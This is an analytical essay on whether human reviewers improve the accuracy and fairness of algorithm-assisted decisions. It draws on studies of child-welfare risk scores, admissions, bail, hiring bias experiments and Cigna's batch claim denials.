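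*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) traces much of the research on algorithm aversion to experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred human judgement, even when they had seen clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. One task was to predict MBA students' performance from their admissions data, which is close to what many reviewers do. The aversion seems to come partly from a lack of control. Later experiments found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its output, and that they will knowingly give up some accuracy to do so.

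By contrast, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. The two findings are compatible if people become averse to an algorithm mainly after seeing it fail. Reviewers of applications might then become too sceptical, because they will remember a strong candidate the tool recommended refusing and forget the many recommendations that were about right.

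An organisation can't safely assume that its reviewers will lean towards either automation bias or algorithm aversion. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the bias depends partly on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is an answer to find, and aversion in predictions of how people will behave. This pattern suggests that someone choosing grant applicants would be averse, but Ziadeh and Knoche's survey found automation bias mostly in prediction tasks.

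Recordings from Douglas County, Colorado, show how child welfare staff set a tool's output aside. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. These reports are not applications, but the teams were also sorting cases with the help of a score. They discussed 207 reports, spending about 12 minutes on each. The tool scored from 1 to 20 the risk that a child would enter care outside the home within two years. Teams with access to the score looked at it after discussing the report.

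When the score agreed with their view, the caseworkers accepted it, and the researchers found nobody who questioned such a score. The teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they looked for reasons why it was wrong. They thought it relied too heavily on old records, gave too much weight to a parent's drinking, or missed the context. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both cases, the team had planned to take no further action but changed its mind after seeing the score, which was 16 in one case and 20 in the other.

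Some of the caseworkers' objections were sound. The tool did not use the new report, so its score didn't reflect an injury described there. But this was equally true of the scores that the teams accepted, and a reviewer who relies on an objection that applies to every score will override right and wrong recommendations at similar rates. Other objections rested on guesses about how the tool worked. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. Because the teams questioned only the scores they disliked, they also couldn't find mistakes that they shared with the tool.

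The transcripts don't show which decisions were right, so nobody can calculate *h* or *f* from them. They also come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and staff may have learned to use it better since.

The most direct evidence on applications comes from a selective US university. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 real applications in the 2021–22 admissions round. They trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of the applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, without knowing which model it came from. When an applicant's two scores differed, chance therefore determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower one.

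Which score officers happened to see made little difference. Where the models disagreed, officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of 0.42 percentage points could easily be chance (*p* = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened. If officers had simply deferred to the score, the difference should have been much clearer.

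However, the experiment does not rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, and an increase of one point from a base of 4% would mean a quarter more admissions. Lee and colleagues also note that their design can't show whether officers gave the score little weight or took it seriously but discounted modest differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the score, which the researchers treat as evidence that it mattered. But the models were trained on the university's past decisions, so their scores would track admissions even if no officer looked at them.

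The result shows that officers did not follow the score mechanically, but not whether they departed from it in the right cases. Lee and colleagues do not try to answer that question because selective admissions serve several competing goals and have no single correct answer. The university had also presented the score to officers as a rough guide to where to direct their attention, so they were free to give it little weight.

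### Whether reviewers can tell which recommendations are wrong

Researchers can study corrections properly only if they know which recommendations were wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made such a study possible. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reported cases before deciding whether to investigate. If the score for the child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the tool flagged the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had miscalculated some inputs, partly by returning zeros where the records contained other values.

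De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, they investigated high-risk cases as often as when the flag appeared.

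The extra investigations also seem to have found families who needed help. Among the investigated cases in that middle band, the county accepted for services more than half of those that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. The county's own staff made those decisions, so this isn't an independent check, but it suggests that the hotline workers had noticed real signs of need.

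Staff probably overrode more correct flags than mistaken ones. They chose not to investigate 34 of every 100 flagged cases, so most of their overrides were corrections only if more than 17 of those 34 flags were mistaken. Since staff overrode 43% of mistaken flags, there would have to be about 40 mistaken flags in every 100. That seems unlikely, because most displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones.

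The staff's decisions may still have been good. The study counts a flag as mistaken if the model would not have raised it with the right inputs, even if the family did need an investigation. The staff also had to consider what the caller had just told them and whether a recent investigation had covered the same ground. The study is therefore good evidence that people can notice a faulty score, but weaker evidence that their overrides are better than the recommendations of a tool that works properly.

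An experiment in Zurich found no ability among participants to pick the right recommendations to override. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people to predict American high-school students' percentile ranks in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic status and the student's favourite subject, and received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 184 could adjust the recommendations, while the other 108 had to accept them.

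The participants who could make adjustments did slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles against 17.4. They changed 63% of the recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But they changed 60% of the least accurate recommendations (roughly the worst quarter) and 64% of the others. When they changed one of the least accurate recommendations, they also moved it less, by an average of 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others. If any adjustment counts as an override and only large errors count as wrong recommendations, *h* was slightly lower than *f*.

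The participants probably could not have done much better. They saw only the student's profile, which contained the same facts the model had used, and a recommendation was badly wrong when the student had done far better or worse than that profile suggested. The participants also received no feedback on their accuracy, and most were probably unfamiliar with American schools. The experiment provides little evidence about how an expert with a full file would perform, but it is a reasonable warning to employers whose recruiters see only the form that the software has already scored.

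Experience doesn't guarantee good overrides either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its bail recommendations, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides make *h* equal to *f*, so they reduce errors only if the tool is wrong more than half the time. The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. An average over all the judges would have hidden this group, and a ban on overrides would have wasted their skill.

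### People, tools and the two together

For a while, the standard summary of research on combining people with AI was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Reports of such studies often mention only the first comparison, which shows that the AI helps the reviewer. A comparison with the AI alone is needed to tell whether the reviewer improves on the AI's results.

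When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together outperformed either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same screen layout and the same AI accuracy, 73%, for different tasks. Participants who had to spot fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, so their involvement raised the error rate from the AI's 27% to 31%. Participants who classified images of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. They lowered the error rate from 27% to 10%, so they corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes, an *h* of 63% or more. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

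Stronger AI systems have since replaced many of those in these experiments. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make it harder for a reviewer to improve accuracy, as the override condition also implies. Still, a newer tool isn't necessarily better than people at choosing applicants. No model can predict perfectly which projects will succeed, and a model that learns from an organisation's past choices may also learn its mistakes.

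Newer work suggests that the experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback. With feedback, the person and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and without it slightly worse (by 0.17), though neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

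The gap between studies with and without feedback was wider when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, though this estimate is uncertain, and explanations without feedback with a clear loss of 0.31. This may be because explanations make wrong advice more persuasive unless people can find out when it misleads them. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have differed in other ways.

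Organisations that rank applications will find this advice hard to follow, because feedback works best when it is quick and accurate, and a funder may wait years to learn how a project turned out. Reviewers could still get quick feedback on facts, such as whether an applicant met the residence rule, or on practice cases that a panel has already assessed.

Two recent randomised trials in child protection measured what happened to families, which few experiments can do. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a risk tool for child-protection workers in a trial with 4,681 observations. Access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors could see a risk score, they provided more services and foster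 placements to the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

These outcomes are better than the Douglas County transcripts would suggest, so the effect of a score probably depends a good deal on the agency that uses it. The trials compared staff who had a tool with staff who did not, so they show that a score can improve human decisions, but not directly that staff improved on the score. Grimon and Mills examine whether staff add to the score by using simulations, which indicate that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation. That is encouraging, though the simulations have to estimate what would have happened to children under decisions that nobody made.

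### Information that the tool lacks

Experts are most likely to outperform a tool when they know something relevant that it did not use. The Allegheny staff had several advantages that the Zurich participants lacked. They could open the original records, which still held the correct family history when the software had returned a zero. They also had information from the call, and most had learned to interpret such records before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, and ask whether staff who start after a tool's introduction will do as well.

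*Human versus Machine*, by Akmanchi, Bird and Castleman, tested the value of personal knowledge more directly by comparing college advisers' predictions about their students with an algorithm's. The advisers were slightly more accurate overall, but their advantage came mostly from students they had dealt with more often. For students they had dealt with less, the algorithm was about as accurate, even though the advisers still had much more information. A reviewer who has met a candidate once for 20 minutes therefore shouldn't be confident of predicting better than the score.

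Similarly, the notes from Grimon and Mills's trial suggest that the algorithm led workers to pay more attention to information that complemented it. This divides the work efficiently. A grants officer who telephones a referee or reads an attachment that the tool ignored might learn something that justifies an override, whereas adding up the applicant's past awards again would mostly repeat what the tool did.

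Suppose Reviewer C at the fund overrides a recommendation only after finding a relevant fact that the tool did not have. Reviewer C overrides 30% of the wrong recommendations and 1% of the right ones. This corrects 12 of the tool's 40 errors and adds about 2, leaving about 30, slightly more than Reviewer A leaves. But Reviewer C is 30 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If a better tool were wrong only 4% of the time, Reviewer C would reduce the errors in 200 recommendations from 8 to about 7.5, while Reviewer A would increase them to about 14.

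This advantage may shrink. Eiermann and colleagues note that newer AI tools can analyse written descriptions of a family's situation, which the Douglas County tool could not use. A language model can likewise read an applicant's covering letter and references. Reviewers will then have to look further for information the tool lacks, perhaps by asking the applicant.

People can also contribute without overriding anything. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, because the two made different kinds of mistake that tended to cancel out. A fund could do the same by having a person score each application without seeing the tool's score, then averaging the two.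 This would take as much staff time as a full reading.

### Review for reasons other than accuracy

Some people might still defend Reviewer B, because accuracy is not the only purpose of review. Sele and Chugunova observe that the law also uses human oversight to preserve human agency and accountability and to provide legal safeguards. Participants in their experiment were asked how often a person should stay involved in important decisions made with algorithms, and their average answer was 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). They may care about more than the error rate, like the applicants who want individual attention or someone to answer for a refusal.

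Some apparent errors are disagreements about the goal. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges in Virginia were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. If the only aim were to predict reoffending, many of these decisions would look like mistakes. But a judge may believe young people deserve another chance, which the score doesn't measure. Similarly, a fund might want to support first-time applicants even though experienced ones are safer. An override that serves this aim is not an error, so the fund has to decide what counts as a right decision before it calculates *h* and *f*.

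This reply doesn't justify decisions that are wrong by the organisation's own standard. Some of Reviewer B's 16 bad overrides may be refusals of deserving projects that the tool would have funded. A person could explain the decision to those applicants, but most would rather have had the grant. Accountability also doesn't require a reviewer to override often. Reviewer C can read every file, give reasons and answer for the outcome while accepting most recommendations.

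If Reviewer B is the only reviewer available, the fund has to decide whether human involvement is worth six extra errors in every 200 decisions. Those errors could be acceptable for a small arts grant, where applicants care about a thoughtful reply, but they would be much harder to justify for an emergency payment.

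## Whether human review removes discrimination

Six extra errors in every 200 decisions would be worse if they all affected the same group of applicants. Lawmakers often present human review as a safeguard against this kind of discrimination. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of certain systems, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that this requirement covers discrimination as well as accuracy.

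Human review can remove discrimination only if reviewers notice that an AI tool is biased, correct the bias, and don't add new bias through their own preferences. A reviewer can do one of these and fail at another, so the evidence for each should be assessed separately.

### A pattern that no single file shows

In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 400 applications for a trainee scheme, half from men and half from women. The two groups are equally qualified. The AI tool recommends interviewing every strong candidate and rejecting every weak one, but it treats borderline men and women differently, perhaps because it marks people down for gaps in employment.

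| Candidates recommended for interview | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Borderline | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Weak | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All | 110 of 200 (55%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

A careful reviewer could defend each of the tool's recommendations to refuse the 70 borderline women, because every borderline file contains a real weakness. The reviewer can read all 400 files without finding one recommendation that is clearly wrong, and still approve a process that interviews women at 73% of the rate for men. The override condition doesn't help here because it counts only recommendations that are wrong for the individual applicant.

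The reviewer would see the problem only by remembering that men with similar weaknesses got through. A reviewer who handles 20 files a day sees about five borderline women and five borderline men, and on roughly one day in four the tool will recommend at least as many of the women as of the men. The managers in the ICO's recruitment study mostly looked at green candidates, so they would have had even less to compare. But the gap is clear in a spreadsheet of all 400 outcomes. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000.

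The 80% rule, a common test from US employment guidelines, treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. The trainee scheme fails this test. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, call the test only a rule of thumb and prefer to compare people with similar qualifications. Among the borderline candidates, the women's selection rate is half the men's.

### People who followed a biased tool

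The University of Washington's experiment with simulated hiring advice put people in much the same position as this reviewer. Wilson and colleagues gave each participant a job description and five CVs. Four were from equally qualified men, two of them white and two from one other racial group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was from an unqualified candidate. Participants had four minutes to choose three people to interview, so anyone who rejected the unqualified candidate had to take two from one group and one from the other. A single choice like this can't prove bias, but the researchers had 1,526 of them to analyse.

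The researchers copied the strength of the moderate bias from three real language models. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or computer systems analyst, the moderately biased advice favoured white candidates 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the bias, the figures were 26% and 25%, so participants did not correct the bias in either direction. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, told the University of Washington, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." But most participants also accepted obvious bias, resisting only a little when the tool recommended candidates of only one race.

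Participants may have used the advice only to break ties, since the four candidates were equally good. A fair-minded recruiter could do the same with borderline applicants, and would then reproduce the tool's bias without having any of their own. The participants were also online volunteers, not recruiters, although those with more hiring experience did not choose noticeably differently.

The university suggested that employers might reduce bias by adding an implicit association test to their training. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with, for example, words about status. Taking it before the task appeared to shift choices away from stereotypes by 13%, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the shift came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs,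 an effect employers are unlikely to want from anti-bias training.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

Telling reviewers that a tool is biased should help, since they no longer have to discover the bias themselves. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tried this in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues.

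The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they hired did more sums or the person they lent to repaid more. 460 professionals worked alone, 474 had a "fair" tool that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a "generic" tool that used both. The generic tool strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much each characteristic counted.

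The warning made no difference to how closely people followed the tool. With either the fair or the generic tool, they chose the applicant it rated higher only about 55% of the time, even when its two grades were far apart. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women, while those with the fair tool favoured neither sex and those with the generic tool favoured men. The generic tool also made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair tool did not reduce bias by nationality.

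A tool that people followed only loosely could still reverse their preference between men and women, because a slight influence in the same direction on thousands of choices is enough to change the totals. A high override rate therefore doesn't necessarily protect applicants from a biased tool.

The professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic tool, because it was more accurate than the fair one (91% against 85% for hiring) and nobody paid them to treat groups equally. Real employers often reward recruiters in a similar way. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded from the study that "human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination".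 That seems right for reviewers who know about a bias but have no instructions for handling it. The participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

### The reviewers' own preferences

Reviewers can also make discrimination worse while helping individual candidates. Suppose the trainee scheme's reviewers interview 20 borderline candidates whom the tool would have refused, 14 of the 40 men and 6 of the 70 women. Each override helps someone with a decent case. But the interview rate rises to 62% for men and only 43% for women, so the women's rate falls from 73% to 69% of the men's.

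This can happen through selective adherence, which means following a recommendation more readily when it fits an existing belief, such as a stereotype. Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), who showed participants in the Netherlands a prediction that conflicted with other evidence about a teacher's performance. Participants showed no sign of automation bias, since they did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's. However, in one experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

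Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. They suggest the officials were unusually alert to discrimination because the study came soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. If so, awareness can help, but it is unclear how long the effect lasts or whether training could produce it without a scandal.

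The other experiments also provide little evidence of selective adherence among reviewers. In the Joint Research Centre's study, people's stated preferences affected their choices about as much with a tool as without one. In Washington, participants' racial associations and beliefs did not predict how they responded to the advice. Ordinary favouritism was easier to find, as the Italian professionals preferred Italian applicants and the Germans preferred German ones. Having a tool did not stop them from acting on such preferences.

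Research on bail is more worrying, though it concerns judges rather than people who review applications. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Albright of judges who saw an algorithm's recommendations. The judges disagreed with the algorithm more often for certain types of defendant. Their decisions were more racially unequal than both the algorithm's recommendations and the decisions judges made before it was introduced.

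Removing sensitive information from the tool may not prevent this if reviewers can still see it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) models a decision-maker who begins with beliefs about applicants and updates them using the tool's prediction. A simple version is

estimate = *k* × score + (1 − *k*) × expectation

where *k* is the weight the reviewer gives the score. Suppose a reviewer expects 60 marks from one group and 50 from another, and sees an applicant from each with a score of 70. If the score is highly informative and *k* is 0.8, the reviewer's estimates are 68 and 66. If the tool loses useful information and *k* falls to 0.4, they are 64 and 58. The tool treats the two applicants identically in both cases, but the less informative score leaves more room for the reviewer's prejudice. This didn't seem to happen with the Joint Research Centre's fair tool, which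 was less accurate but did not make people's own preferences more influential.

### The child-welfare workers who narrowed the gap

The best-known evidence that reviewers can reduce discrimination comes from child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County. Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the screening tool scored 15 or higher out of 20. Under that policy, the investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the staff's decisions.

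After the county supplied better data, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported new figures. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. The corrected data did not support the earlier finding that the tool was more accurate than the staff, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was better.

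The hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while staff investigated about 47%, so the two gaps aren't fully comparable. But a stricter policy of investigating only the children the tool marked for mandatory investigation would still have left a wider gap than the staff did. The tool marked 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, a difference of 11.7 points. A narrower gap also isn't necessarily fairer, since more children in one group may have needed help.

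Interviews with nine caseworkers and four supervisors help explain how staff narrowed the racial gap. Most thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's official records, such as prison sentences, welfare claims and treatment at public clinics. A richer family with the same problems might see a private therapist and leave no record. Black families tend to have more of these records, so staff who discounted an irrelevant one also reduced the gap, often without meaning to. One supervisor called the reduction "not the intention, just the outcome". But five caseworkers deliberately allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Staff also discussed difficult cases with each other, which may have tempered individual prejudices. They were not surprised when the researchers showed them the figures, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*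 (2022), a summary of the research.

The staff could see one cause of the racial pattern in a single file, though not the pattern itself. A similar check might work at the trainee scheme. A reviewer who knows that the tool penalises gaps in employment can check why a candidate has one, which would help many of the women without counting them. In the Washington experiment, however, the bias followed candidates' race, and the CVs contained no mistake for a careful reader to find.

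### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies also use different comparisons. The Washington researchers asked whether a biased tool made people's choices more biased, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether people's decisions were less unequal than the tool's would have been. A tool can make people's decisions more biased even if those decisions are still less unequal than the tool's own, as the figures for all three arrangements show.

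| | People without the tool | Tool alone | People with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, moderate bias: white candidates favoured | 49% | 74% | 75% |
| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias: white candidates favoured | 49% | 100% | 90% |
| Stapleton and colleagues: gap between Black and white investigation rates | 7.8 points | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

The Washington figures are for high-status jobs with advice that favoured white candidates, and the first Allegheny figure is from before the county introduced its tool. In Washington, people reduced the tool's severe bias by about 10 points, which looks like a success only if one ignores how they chose without advice. In Allegheny, the gap hardly changed once the tool was in use. The staff usefully prevented the tool from making inequality worse, but they did not remove the existing inequality.

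Even so, the Allegheny staff resisted their tool much better than the Washington participants did, probably because they had far more information and experience. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that the decisions of workers who had done the job before the tool arrived matched its scores less closely than those of less experienced colleagues. It found no evidence that the effect of experience varied with a child's race, so experience may explain the staff's independence better than it explains the narrower racial gap.

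A newer study by Kaya and Bogers offers encouraging evidence from hiring. It examined recruiters' work on 58,765 jobs at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters search a database of CVs for people to contact, and can first look at a list of candidates recommended by AI. Recruiters who worked without the list were fairer to men and women than the list was. Those who considered the recommendations and then searched for more candidates were the fairest.

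Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so they could not have noticed a gender pattern and had little chance to favour either sex deliberately. They could also add people the tool had missed, which a reviewer who only approves a shortlist can't do. But recruiters decided for each job whether to use the list, partly based on how difficult the job looked, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the result. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the companies hired.

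Sometimes a tool reduces bias in the people who use it. In the child-protection trial by Grimon and Mills, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with low risk scores than other children with low scores. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were Black, so the true effect could be much smaller. The researchers' simulations suggest that staff protected Hispanic and low-income children from extra investigations the tool alone would have caused.

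### What to ask of reviewers and what to audit

A reviewer can reasonably be expected to correct a cause of discrimination that appears in the file, such as an unexplained career break or a foreign qualification that the tool misread. To do this, the reviewer needs to know the tool's likely faults and have enough information to check for them. Reviewers should also report a suspicion that the tool treats a group badly, even if they can't prove it.

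Reviewers can't be expected to certify that the whole process is fair. Somebody else has to count the outcomes by group, and should do so separately for the tool's recommendations, the reviewers' overrides and the final decisions. At the trainee scheme, the final figures alone would show that women do worse, but not that the reviewers had added to a problem that began with the tool. The separate counts would show that reviewers overturned 35% of the tool's borderline refusals for men, and only 9% for women. The audit also has to include the applications that no reviewer opened.

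Auditors need a definition of fairness before they start. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that people often don't know what the unbiased outcome would have been, and asks whether an organisation's overseers are bound by the definition that the tool's supplier chose. The organisation should settle openly which definition applies. If each recruiter decides alone, one may aim for equal interview rates across groups while another looks only at qualifications, and applicants' chances will depend on who reads their file.

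An audit can show a disparity between men and women without explaining it. The employer could then ask reviewers to compare the 70 refused borderline women with the 60 recommended borderline men. If they find that employment gaps account for most of the difference, the employer can change the tool or tell reviewers to ignore its penalty for those gaps. That is better than leaving reviewers to reduce the disparity by accepting women because they are women, which would be unfair to some of the men and may be unlawful.

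Audits work poorly for small groups. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, with the same interview rates of 55% and 40%, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 40% of the time. An employer with three deaf applicants a year would need many years of data to produce a useful statistic. Those applicants depend on a reviewer to notice when the tool has misjudged their video interviews.

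## Time, authority and the order in which evidence is shown

A reviewer has to watch a deaf applicant's video interview to notice that a tool has misjudged it. Watching takes longer than reading a score, and changing the outcome can mean extra paperwork or an awkward conversation with a manager. Even a skilled reviewer may therefore accept a recommendation they would have rejected in better conditions. Employers and agencies control most of these conditions, and some are easy to change.

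### Six minutes or 72 seconds

The invented fund had 100 hours for reading, or half an hour for each of the 200 applications above its cut-off. If a budget cut leaves it with 20 hours, staff can give those 200 applications 6 minutes each, or all 1,000 applications 72 seconds each. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 1,500 words in 6 minutes and 300 in 72 seconds. If a typical application has 4,000 words, neither is enough to read it in full, even with no time spent thinking or writing.

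Draft guidance from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. It suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to see how long an assessment takes, and asking how many assessments they make each day and whether they have a quota. An organisation can do this before it adopts a tool. If a proper reading takes 16 minutes and the rota allows 6, managers will know that reviewers will skip most of the file.

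Reviewers who are short of time also lean more on the tool, as the pathologists did when they had only 10 seconds per image.

A minimum time per file would be easy to evade, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. Very short times are more informative, because nobody can assess 4,000 words in two seconds.

### Cigna's batches

The best-known example of reviewers approving a system's output very quickly comes from Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis, and sent the mismatches to the company's doctors to refuse. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours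 in total, whereas six minutes per claim would have taken 30,000.

The average probably overstates the attention each claim received. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 refusals took about 10 seconds, so the doctors were signing refusals in batches. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Former employees also said that the doctors did not see patients' records. If so, working more slowly would not have helped. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had handled.

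Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. It also said these reviews happen after treatment, so a refusal affects who pays and does not stop anyone from getting care.

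Alan Muney, a former executive who helped create the system, defended it on grounds of cost, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse and that reviewing each one manually would require many more doctors. This would be a good argument if the list settled every case, as a minimum qualification can for a job. But Cigna was refusing claims as not "medically necessary", which can depend on the patient. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill after Cigna refused to cover a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, but an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Most such mistakes would never be discovered, since Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

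Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed but dismissed, with permission to amend, the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reported that the judge also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether it is one matters little here, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the result of a simple list of rules as easily as a machine-learning score.

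As of 24 August 2026, the California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' signatures amounted to a proper review. The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties asked for more time that day in Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A parallel case is under way in Connecticut.

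### The right to override and the cost of using it

A reviewer has formal authority if the rules allow them to change the outcome, as the ICO's criteria and California's definition require. Practical authority also depends on the burden an override places on the reviewer.

Suppose that at the fund, accepting a recommendation takes one click, while overriding it requires a 10-minute written justification. A perfect reviewer, who overrides all 40 wrong recommendations, would spend 400 of the available 1,200 minutes writing justifications. That leaves 4 minutes to read each file instead of 6. A reviewer who overrides nothing keeps the full 6 minutes. The fund could instead require a two-minute note on every decision. The notes would still take 400 minutes, but agreeing and disagreeing would take the same time.

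A manager who judges reviewers only by results will blame them more often for overriding refusals than for accepting them, even without meaning to. If a reviewer overrides a refusal and the project fails, the failure is visible and the reviewer's name is on the decision, whereas nobody learns what a wrongly refused project would have achieved. A fairer manager would look at the reasons for a sample of both kinds of decision.

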